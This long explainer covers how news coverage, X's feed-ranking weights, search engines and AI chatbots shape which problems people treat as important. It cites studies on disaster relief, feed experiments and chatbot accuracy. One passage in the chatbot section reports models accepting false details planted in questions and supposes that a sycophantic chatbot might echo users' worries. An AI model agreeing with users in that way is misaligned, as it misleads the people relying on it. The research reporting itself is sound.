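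That estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks cover when little else is happening. A huge earthquake gets relief whatever is on television, and most small landslides get none. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points.

Because the Olympics might distract ambassadors as well as broadcasters, Eisensee and Strömberg also left out the four most political Games, and the effect on relief was just as strong. The estimates were also similar, though less precise, when they left out the third of cases in each year with the most competing news. They couldn't establish why coverage matters. Voters may press for relief, or officials may want good publicity or take coverage as a sign that the public cares.

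Some kinds of disaster needed far more deaths than others to get on television:

| Disaster | Share the networks covered | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

A disaster in Africa also needed about 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe.

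The figure of 38,920 for food shortages is widely quoted but very uncertain. In the model behind the table, ten times as many deaths raise the chance of coverage by only about 14 percentage points. With equal deaths, food shortages are 64 points less likely to be covered than volcanoes, so they need between four and five tenfold increases in deaths to get the same chance of coverage. The data include only 38 food shortages, and moving their estimate by one standard error in either direction would change the figure to about 7,500 or 200,000. The general conclusion that slow disasters need many more deaths than spectacular ones to get the same coverage is much safer than any particular ratio.

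### Relief wins votes

Officials who know about a danger can spend money before it strikes or afterwards. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending in about 3,100 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, won the party no votes. Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, and not when it was collective help, such as clearing debris.

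Healy and Malhotra also compared preparedness spending with later damage to property and crops. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and wear. The uncertainty range for the $7 estimate is roughly $1.60 to $13. The government may have chosen the best projects first, so the next dollar could save less, but the estimate also leaves out any lives saved. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a similar figure from the US Chamber of Commerce, $13 saved per dollar.

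These results mean that officials have a bad incentive to favor relief over preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that winning one extra vote takes about $27,000 of relief. By their estimates, a president who moved $27 million from relief to preparedness would lose about 1,000 votes but save the country about $400 million. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

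Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% said the government should put prevention first and 20% said relief. Most Trump voters and most people who distrust government chose prevention, and support for it fell only a little after people read arguments for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which the median respondent gave preparedness 48% of a hypothetical disaster budget. Its actual share was about 6% in Healy and Malhotra's figures.

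Both studies could be right, because people can favour prevention when an interviewer asks about it and still not think about it when they vote. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters seldom hear what a government has done to prevent disasters, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. Politicians may then wrongly assume that voters who don't mention prevention don't care about it. Legislators typically believe that the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

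If lack of publicity is the problem, officials could win votes by publicising their levees. Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, provides weak evidence of this. It gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to them in the participating counties than elsewhere, although the counties may have differed in other ways.

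A disaster elsewhere can also provide the publicity. In January 2005 experts were calling the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, with 67% support in Los Angeles County, which would gain little from it. New Orleans had also flooded in 1965, during Hurricane Betsy. The federal government then expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978, but the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit.

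### Pandemics, nuclear weapons and asteroids

Since bursts of attention fade, their value depends largely on what they leave behind.

US pandemic funding has risen with outbreaks and fallen after them. Fear of bird flu led Congress to provide about $6 billion in 2005 and 2006. Congress provided more than $7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. Routine budgets shrank between these emergencies, and federal money for preparing hospitals fell from about $515 million a year in the early 2000s to about $275 million in 2020. When Zika spread in 2016, Congress took about seven months to approve new money, and in the meantime officials used funds meant for Ebola.

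Part of the decline after each outbreak is reasonable, because nobody needs to keep paying for treatment once the patients have recovered. But the hospital money pays for things that have to be ready before an outbreak. Even COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans, didn't reliably end the cycle. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress never funded the plan as a whole.

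Two earlier scares did lead to permanent changes. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations, which now require countries to report possible international health emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them. After the bird flu scare, Congress created BARDA, an agency that pays for vaccines and drugs that companies have little commercial reason to develop. BARDA therefore already existed when COVID-19 vaccines needed funding in 2020. Politicians can still cut a permanent agency's work, though. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects.

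The nuclear freeze movement attracted far more public attention than pandemic planning ever had. It grew out of a 1980 proposal by the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and that year voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 presidential election.

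The freeze never became policy. The lasting result of those years was a treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. It remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2019. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Lawrence Wittner argues that protest pushed Reagan towards negotiation, while others give more credit to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, after the freeze campaign had peaked. The timing is consistent with either a delayed effect or no effect.

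The search for dangerous asteroids made steadier progress with much less attention. Astronomers gave Congress a plan for a systematic search in 1992. Two years later, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. For much of that time it spent only about $4 million a year on the search, and it had reached the target by 2011. The target was useful because it let Congress check progress without following the astronomy.

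Americans express concern about asteroids when asked. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 62% said that monitoring them should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 18% for sending people to Mars. But that kind of concern secures only limited funding. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but NASA had found fewer than half by then. The search needed a space telescope costing more than $1 billion, which NASA didn't commit to building until 2022. A burst of attention helped here too. NASA's budget for the search roughly doubled after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people.

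### Quiet politics and loud politics

Asteroid hunters had an advantage over most people working on a danger, because no industry profits from impacts. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that when voters pay little attention to a subject, organised business usually gets its way. Culpepper studied company takeover rules in Europe and Japan. These were technical and interested few voters, so politicians had few votes to gain from them and tended to defer to managers, who understood the subject and cared a great deal about it. Managers found it much harder to get their way on executive pay, which angered voters.

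On this view, when the public isn't paying attention, the decision is left to those who are. For asteroids, those people were astronomers, who wanted the same thing as everyone else. For nuclear power in the 1950s, they were the people building and promoting the reactors.

But public attention can also produce bad laws. In May 1991, after several savage dog attacks, the British press demanded action, and the following month the House of Commons took the Dangerous Dogs Bill through all its stages in a single day. The act banned certain types of dog, including pit bull terriers, but hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. The "three-strikes" laws that followed the surge in crime coverage on American television came about in a similar way.

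Attention can also make a practical question partisan. Frances Lee, who studies the US Congress, found in 2008 that senators were more likely to vote along party lines on an issue if the president had made it a priority. Campaigners who get a president to mention their problem may therefore gain one party's support and lose the other's. That would seriously harm preparations for a danger such as a pandemic, which have to continue through several changes of government.

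Nobody has counted how often quiet or loud politics serves the public. Culpepper's evidence comes from a few countries and one area of policy, and people remember hasty laws better than sensible ones. Still, the cases suggest attention helps most when someone has already worked out what to do. Californian engineers had a long list of weak levees before Katrina, and the astronomers had published their plan before the comet hit Jupiter, but British ministers had to work out their policy on dogs in a few weeks.

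How a law commits money also matters. California's voters approved billions for levees at once, while the hospital preparedness budget needs approval every year, usually when there is no outbreak. But lasting commitments also preserve mistakes. Britain's dog law is still in force after 35 years, which is a good argument for putting a review date in any law passed in a hurry.

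## How feeds and search engines rank problems

A quarter of American adults call social media their main source of news, and half get at least some news there, according to surveys cited in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Social media platforms select posts for each user separately, many times a day, whereas a newspaper editor chooses one front page for all readers. Most platforms use engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or linger.

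### From thousands of posts to thirty-five

X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest feed to describe because it publishes much of its code. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the company added its working ranking weights to that code on 13 August 2026.

According to X (2026), the software first gathers candidate posts, including recent ones from accounts the user follows and others from across the whole network that resemble what the user has reacted to before. It then filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts.

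Next, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of a long list of actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the August code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of that action, not the number of times people have taken it, so people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to affect the score.

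The software then reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score and posts from strangers to 75% of theirs. It also holds back posts that are too similar to each other. The software picks the top 50 out of a few thousand candidates, removes spam and violent material, and shows 35.

The formula doesn't include the number of people a problem harms, so that number can affect the ranking only by changing what users are likely to do.

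### A fight and a disease

Suppose a user follows two accounts. One has posted a video of a street fight that injured two people, and the other has posted new figures on kidney failure, which kills thousands. This example uses invented probabilities and X's weights from August. The weight for tapping "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which Mick, a user, comments on each release of the code.

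| Predicted action | Weight | Street fight | Kidney failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 3% |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.4% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.095** | **0.072** |

The post about the fight ranks higher because people argue about it. Replies add 0.10 to its score and only 0.02 to the score of the post about kidney failure, a difference larger than its overall lead. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 2, the fight post would score 0.035 and the kidney failure post 0.060. The order reverses at a reply weight of about 3.5, even though the posts and the user stay the same.

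X can also raise the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other. With the higher weight, the kidney post would score 0.132, well above the fight post.

Real weights change by more than this example requires. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports that in Twitter's 2023 release, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. A predicted reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a predicted like, compared with ten times in August 2026. By December, Mick reports, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" had changed from −43.2 to −55.72. With only those two changes, the fight would still rank ahead.

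In 2017, Facebook began counting an "angry" reaction as five likes when ranking posts. According to internal documents that the *Washington Post* described in 2021, the company later cut the reaction's weight to zero, and its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence but were just as active.

Published weights still don't show which problems a feed promotes. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the predictions come from models trained on users' behaviour, and that Twitter couldn't release the models without violating users' privacy. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports a similar complaint from researchers about the code X released in January 2026. To find out how a feed affects people's attention, researchers have to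 change the feed and observe the effect.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

A feed could affect which issues people see, which ones they consider most important, and what they believe about them. Most experiments have measured which issues people see and what they believe about them.

The largest experiments on feed ranking took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with the platforms' owner, Meta, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random share of more than 40,000 users. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts, so engagement ranking had been reducing the amount of politics in their feeds. The switch had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, knowledge or hostility to the other party. The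 study's main results did not cover which problems people thought most important. Critics later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election, so the ranked feed used for comparison was not quite the usual one.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied what Twitter's ranking selects. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts those users followed. The users then rated every tweet without being told which feed it came from. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the most recent ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the other political side. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

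Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18). This weakens the defence that feeds just give people what they want. The study also goes further than the trials of Upworthy headlines, because it compared software's choices between different posts rather than different wordings of the same story. Milli and colleagues measured what people saw and how it made them feel. But they recorded whether a tweet was political, not whether it was about crime, housing or disease, so their results don't show which problems gained attention.

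In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder X feeds for some of their 1,256 participants for a week in the summer of 2024. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. People who saw far fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American hostility between parties. However, the confidence intervals run from almost zero to more than four degrees, and they did not ask participants which problems mattered most.

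In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Afterwards, participants ranked policy areas by priority. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved priorities towards inflation, immigration and crime, the issues that Republicans considered important. The average score for sharing those priorities rose from 37.8% to 42.5%, a difference of 4.7 points (confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7).

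This is a modest change. The individual scores are mostly multiples of one third, as they would be if they measured the share of a person's top three priorities that were Republican. If so, one person in seven replacing one issue would produce a 4.7-point change. The result also depends on the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed, which takes some effort to choose. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect. Users who switched the other way, from ranked to chronological, did not significantly change their priorities.

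The mix of posts in each feed helps explain the shift. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. Political posts were slightly more common in the ranked feed, with conservative posts increasing more than liberal ones. People who switched to the ranked feed also began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would still have seen after returning to a chronological feed. This may be why switching the ranking off had so little effect, both here and in the Meta study. However, people who choose different feeds may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

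Participants changed their views as well as their priorities. They became more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and less favourable to Ukraine's president. Hostility between parties didn't change. This is compatible with the reordering experiment, because Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts and little else, while changing the whole feed altered many things at once.

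There is decent evidence that one feed changed how people ranked problems during one summer. The evidence doesn't show whether the ranking got better or worse, because the measure compared people's priorities with a political party's, not with the harm each problem does. A better test would be to raise or lower posts about particular problems, such as kidney failure and street violence, in people's feeds and then ask all participants Gallup's open question.

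Even that test would miss how ranking changes what people write. These experiments changed the feed for a few thousand people while everyone else kept theirs. Campaigners, politicians and newspapers learn what the usual ranking promotes and write more of it, which also changes what appears in a chronological feed. The total effect of ranking on which problems get attention could be much larger than any of these studies found.

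### Search needs a question

A search engine also gathers candidates and ranks them, but only after the user has chosen a subject and typed a query. Someone who is always tired can search for that symptom and learn about kidney disease, but someone whose tap water contains an odourless chemical they have never heard of has no reason to search.

Search engines help people learn more about problems they have already heard of, but do little to introduce them to new ones. If 2% of people have heard of a danger and a tenth of those look it up, even a perfect search engine informs only 0.2% of the population. Better results can't raise that figure much, but a single evening of television news can. Suggested queries and lists of trending searches can introduce people to unfamiliar problems, but they mostly reflect what other people are already looking for.

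Once people search for something, the order of the results affects what they believe about it. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson found in 2015 that search rankings biased towards one candidate could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. But Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies that found little evidence that Google encloses people in political "filter bubbles". If two neighbours learn about different problems from the same search engine, it is most likely because they searched for different things.

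### Ranking by something other than engagement

Feeds could instead rank posts by what users say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished news that draws engagement from news they thought an ideal feed should put first. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose which values their feed should promote, and found that the resulting order had no correlation with the order based on engagement.

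Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty the user had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Attacks on that side were about as common as before. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, the simulation may have had few civil ones from the other side.

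Neglected problems give another reason for caution, because the preferred tweets were also happier, less sad and less anxious. A report on a famine is bound to be sad, so people who want a more pleasant feed might see fewer such reports.

A second approach ranks posts higher when opposed groups both approve of them. Suppose 60% of left-wing users and 4% of right-wing users approve of a post attacking a politician, while 28% of each group approve of a post about a cracked dam. The attack has the higher average approval, 32% to 28%. But if the software multiplies the two shares, the dam scores higher, 0.078 to 0.024. X uses a more elaborate version of this method to decide which Community Notes (corrections written by users) to display. The method suits problems that both sides would be glad to fix, like the dam. It would have done little for the campaign against slavery, which divided people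 because some of them profited from the harm.

The most direct method is to add an importance score, I, to the formula:

score = Σ (weight × probability) + λI

Here λ is the weight given to importance. If kidney failure has an importance of 1 and the street fight 0, any λ above 0.023 puts kidney failure first. At that threshold, importance adds only as much to a post's score as a rise of 0.12 percentage points in the predicted chance of someone copying its link. A platform probably needn't lose much engagement, either. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent when they moved hostile posts down, though they could have missed a small loss.

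No platform appears to have published a field test of a general importance score. A score based on a post's subject would promote a fake cure for kidney failure along with the real figures. Users would also learn to attach important subjects to trivial posts. For catastrophic risks, the score would depend on whether the company believed the specialists or the superforecasters, and that choice would determine how often millions of people saw the subject.

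To rank problems by importance, someone would have to decide what is important, and it is hard to think of a company or government that everyone would trust to do it. Platforms already make such decisions indirectly, since giving replies a weight of 5 instead of 2 can push posts about a disease far below posts about a street fight. But the engineer who sets that weight isn't explicitly choosing between the two problems. A platform's owner, or a minister who wanted people to think about something else, would be much more tempted to manipulate an official importance score than a reply weight.

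Platforms could avoid a single official score by letting users choose among several, published by health agencies, newspapers or campaign groups. Users could then at least see that the scores disagree. Most people would probably keep the default, though. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, X offered two feeds, and 76% of the participants were using the default.

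## What chatbots and AI summaries bring to people's notice

Someone who would never think to look up an odourless chemical in their tap water may still ask a chatbot whether to buy a water filter. A good answer might mention that the water company reported the chemical last spring. Chatbots, AI search summaries and AI browsers are AI intermediaries, which stand between people and sources of information. Unlike a feed or a search engine, which selects from existing texts, an AI intermediary writes a new one, so it can raise a problem that nobody asked about or leave out one that every source mentions.

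### Who asks chatbots about the news

Few people get much of their news from chatbots yet. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The figures come from a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette points out that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

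American polls before the November midterm elections gave different figures for how many people use AI for election information. In late September, Labow reports, 21% of adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8% were using chatbots for election information in mid-October. Much of the gap is probably because the September figures include people who planned to use AI but didn't. Some respondents in the September poll may also have counted the AI summaries that appear above search results, while Van Green asked about chatbots.

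Chatbots appeal most to people who follow the news closely. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the heaviest news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 9% of undecided voters expected to ask a chatbot about the candidates, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. The least informed viewers were the easiest to influence in the New Haven television experiments, so chatbots may currently be reaching the people whose priorities are hardest to change.

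These users also tend to ask about things they have already heard of. Their most common use of chatbots for news is to ask follow-up questions (42%). In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey of 1,000 Americans in March 2026, 24% said they used chatbots to check something they had seen or heard, and 23% to learn more about a current issue. But 35% of the Reuters Institute's chatbot users ask for the latest news, so the software determines which problems they read about. They make up only about 3.5% of everyone the institute surveyed.

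### From a question to an answer

An answer takes shape in stages, and a problem can enter or drop out at each of them. Here is how that might happen to the chemical in the tap water:

| Stage | The chemical gets in | The chemical drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Is my tap water safe?" | "Which filter removes limescale?" |
| Retrieval | The search finds the water company's report | The report is a scanned file that the search misses |
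| Choice of sources | A local newspaper | A national buyer's guide |
| Compression | 400 words, with room for local test results | 50 words on taste and price |
| Ordering | First sentence | Ninth bullet point |
| Suggested follow-up | "Shall I check your local results?" | "Shall I compare prices?" |

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, provide the best evidence on retrieval and sources. For two weeks in February 2026, they gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about each day's BBC reports. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. These scores slightly overstate the chatbots' ability, because accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions. Still, the chatbots' accuracy is impressive for events only hours old.

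About 72% of the chatbots' 1,497 errors arose because the search found nothing relevant or found a different source with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right source.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English sources, and cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English reports that put the figure at 10% to 12%. The gap is partly because BBC Hindi covers more local news, which the chatbots handled badly in every language. A polluted well that only a Hindi newspaper has reported is therefore probably much more likely to be left out of an answer than a polluted well in Ohio. This is an inference, because Suzgun and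 colleagues chose the subjects themselves and tested whether the answers were right, not which problems the chatbots would raise.

The choice of sources also depends on the chatbot and on legal pressure from publishers. Grok 4 credited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did and GPT-5 hardly ever did. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its site, and some companies probably comply more than others.

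A question can also introduce a problem that doesn't exist. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to their questions, chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The chatbot most prone to this error accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Someone who asks why murder is soaring may therefore get a list of reasons even if it isn't. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users might also agree that whatever they worry about is the most urgent problem, but these tests used factual details, not priorities.

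### What survives a summary

AI browsers can summarise an article while the user has it open. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected summaries that the AI features of Chrome, Edge and Comet wrote for 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The rest contained something the article didn't confirm, often extra background or a loose paraphrase.

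The summaries were also calmer than the articles:

| Quality | Articles with it that got a more neutral summary | Articles without it whose summary added it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Fear is the exception. At these rates, summaries would add fear as often as they reduce it when about 36% of articles express fear, because 0.36 × 21.2% is roughly 0.64 × 11.7%. Xia and colleagues found less fear overall in their summaries. But for someone who mostly reads an outlet where only a fifth of the articles are fearful, the summaries would add fear more often than they reduced it.

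Removing anger from summaries does the opposite of engagement ranking, which selected angrier tweets in the experiment by Milli and colleagues. But readers see these summaries only after opening the article, perhaps because of an angry headline. The summaries can change how people feel about a problem, but they have much less effect on which problems people read about. Making a well-founded warning calmer also isn't necessarily an improvement.

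*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) examined what models leave out as their answers get shorter. The researchers asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and checked the answers against a list of 243 main arguments, based on one written by a professional debater. Depending on the model, 26% to 35% of the arguments never appeared in answers limited to between 50 and 200 words. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model covered more than 58% of the arguments, though most stopped well short of the limit.

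The arguments that came first tended to favor one political side. On social questions, 62.5% of answers opened with an argument from the libertarian side. On economic questions, 57.3% opened with an argument from the left, though there were only nine such questions. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not test whether the order affected readers, and they compared arguments about a problem rather than comparing problems with each other.

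Lists of candidates are closer to lists of problems. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primary elections for governor 88.9% of the time, according to CyberScoop. Voters who see an incomplete list have no obvious reason to suspect that a candidate is missing.

Few people will catch such omissions. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock, 2026) found that between 63% and 70% of people trusted the accuracy of AI answers at least somewhat on subjects such as elections, health and climate change. *State of the Facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that only 20% of Americans find it easy to check whether information from AI is accurate. Noticing that a statement is missing is harder than checking one that is there.

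None of these studies examined the follow-up questions that chatbots suggest. Yet these questions are the most natural place to mention a problem the user has never heard of, because they don't interrupt the answer.

### What models themselves call important

The obvious test is to ask many models to name the world's most important problems, repeatedly and in different words and languages, but nobody seems to have published one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is the nearest thing, though it covers only one danger. Kauk asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% answered between 0% and 70%.

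The models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Kauk thinks the answers largely echo what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, forecasters or surveys. The answers were also less consistent than their narrow range suggests. Only about half the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest came from differences between runs. Averaging five runs raised that share to 85%, but most users ask only once.

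Taken literally, the 10% would put AI near the top of any list of problems ranked by expected harm. Even if only a tenth of it, or 1%, were the chance of extinction within the next century, the expected toll would be 820,000 deaths a year, more than malaria causes. But a model may give that 10% when asked for a probability and still never mention AI when asked to name the world's biggest problems, much as few AI researchers named extinction as their greatest worry.

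Kauk used one English prompt, so nobody knows how much the 10% would change with different wording. That matters because the public's estimates of extinction depended heavily on the format of the question. Tests of other judgements suggest that some models answer much more consistently across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, and Mistral did so on 50%.

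Judgements of urgency are closer to priorities. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), people who spoke different languages largely agreed on how urgent an emergency was. But Llama 3.2, a fairly small model, rated the urgency of the same gas leak differently depending on the language, mostly because of poor translations.

The method Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) used in *Narrowing the Horizon* would suit a proper test of how models rank problems. They asked models for the best solution to climate change in 64 differently worded prompts, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. Researchers could instead ask "What is the most important problem facing the world?" and count how often each problem came up.

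### Better informed, or all alike?

Chatbots have one clear advantage over newspapers because readers can ask them for comparisons that an editor might not find newsworthy. Someone who has just read about a murder can ask how common such murders are and how many people die of heart disease. A chatbot with a search engine could quickly correct someone who believes, as most of Lichtenstein and colleagues' students did, that accidents kill more people than strokes. Dull problems also don't have to compete with dramatic ones for a front page, because a chatbot can easily add a sentence about kidney failure.

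This mostly describes what chatbots *could* do. People have to think to ask for the death rate, and it isn't clear how many do. Models also learn from both distorted news coverage and more reliable sources such as medical papers and official statistics, and nobody appears to have measured which influence is stronger.

Another worry is that models will give millions of people the same priorities. There is decent evidence that models give similar answers. *MillStone* (2025) lists 21 issues, from school vaccine mandates to pit bull bans, on which the models it tested nearly always took the same side. Kauk found that models released since March 2026 differed less in their estimates than older ones. Earlier research had identified post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, as a main cause of uniform answers. Peter and colleagues focus on this stage, and found that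 a model specialising in climate questions helped to preserve a wider range of solutions.

Relying on one shared source can be dangerous even if the source is good. Suppose ten newspapers each have a 50% chance of missing a problem, independently of each other. The chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If everyone instead relies on a single model that misses only 10% of problems, the chance that the whole public misses it is 1 in 10, about 100 times higher.

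Real newspapers copy each other, so they would miss more than this calculation suggests. Several competing chatbots would miss less than a single one would, especially as Suzgun and colleagues found that they draw on different sources. Whether shared priorities are harmful depends on what they are. If every chatbot gave kidney failure the prominence its death toll warrants, millions of people would judge its importance correctly. So far researchers have measured how similar chatbots' answers are, but not whether this makes people's priorities more similar.

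### Will anyone still visit the source?

Chatbots could also undermine the reporting they depend on. If people read only a chatbot's summary of a newspaper's tests of tap water, the newspaper loses their visits and perhaps the money for its next investigation. Outlets would then have less incentive to do original reporting.

Worry about lost visits to original sources goes well beyond the evidence. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of people said they always or often clicked through to the original source from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But these percentages include people who never use chatbots for news, and only 9% of people did so in the 27 markets these figures cover. Among people who use chatbots for news, the share who always or often click through is therefore about 44% (4% divided by 9%), or between 37% and 53% after allowing for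 rounding. People may also exaggerate how often they click.

Chatbot users were somewhat less likely than search users to say they clicked for more detail (51% against 59%), which fits the idea that the chatbot's answer is often enough. But measuring lost visits would require publishers' traffic records, ideally from a period when only a random subset of users had AI summaries. Even readers who click may not reach the outlet that did the reporting, because half the chatbots Suzgun and colleagues tested almost never cited the BBC when answering questions about its stories.

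### A trial of priorities

All these studies examined AI answers or asked people about their habits. To find out whether chatbots and AI summaries change which problems people consider important, researchers would have to assign these tools to people at random and then ask those people about their priorities.

Researchers could pay regular chatbot users to join one of three groups for eight weeks. One group would keep an ordinary chatbot. Another would use the same chatbot, but instructed to state how much harm the problem being discussed does and briefly mention one related problem whenever a conversation touches on health, safety or public affairs. A third would use a search engine with AI summaries turned off. Everyone would answer Gallup's open question at the start, at the end and three months later.

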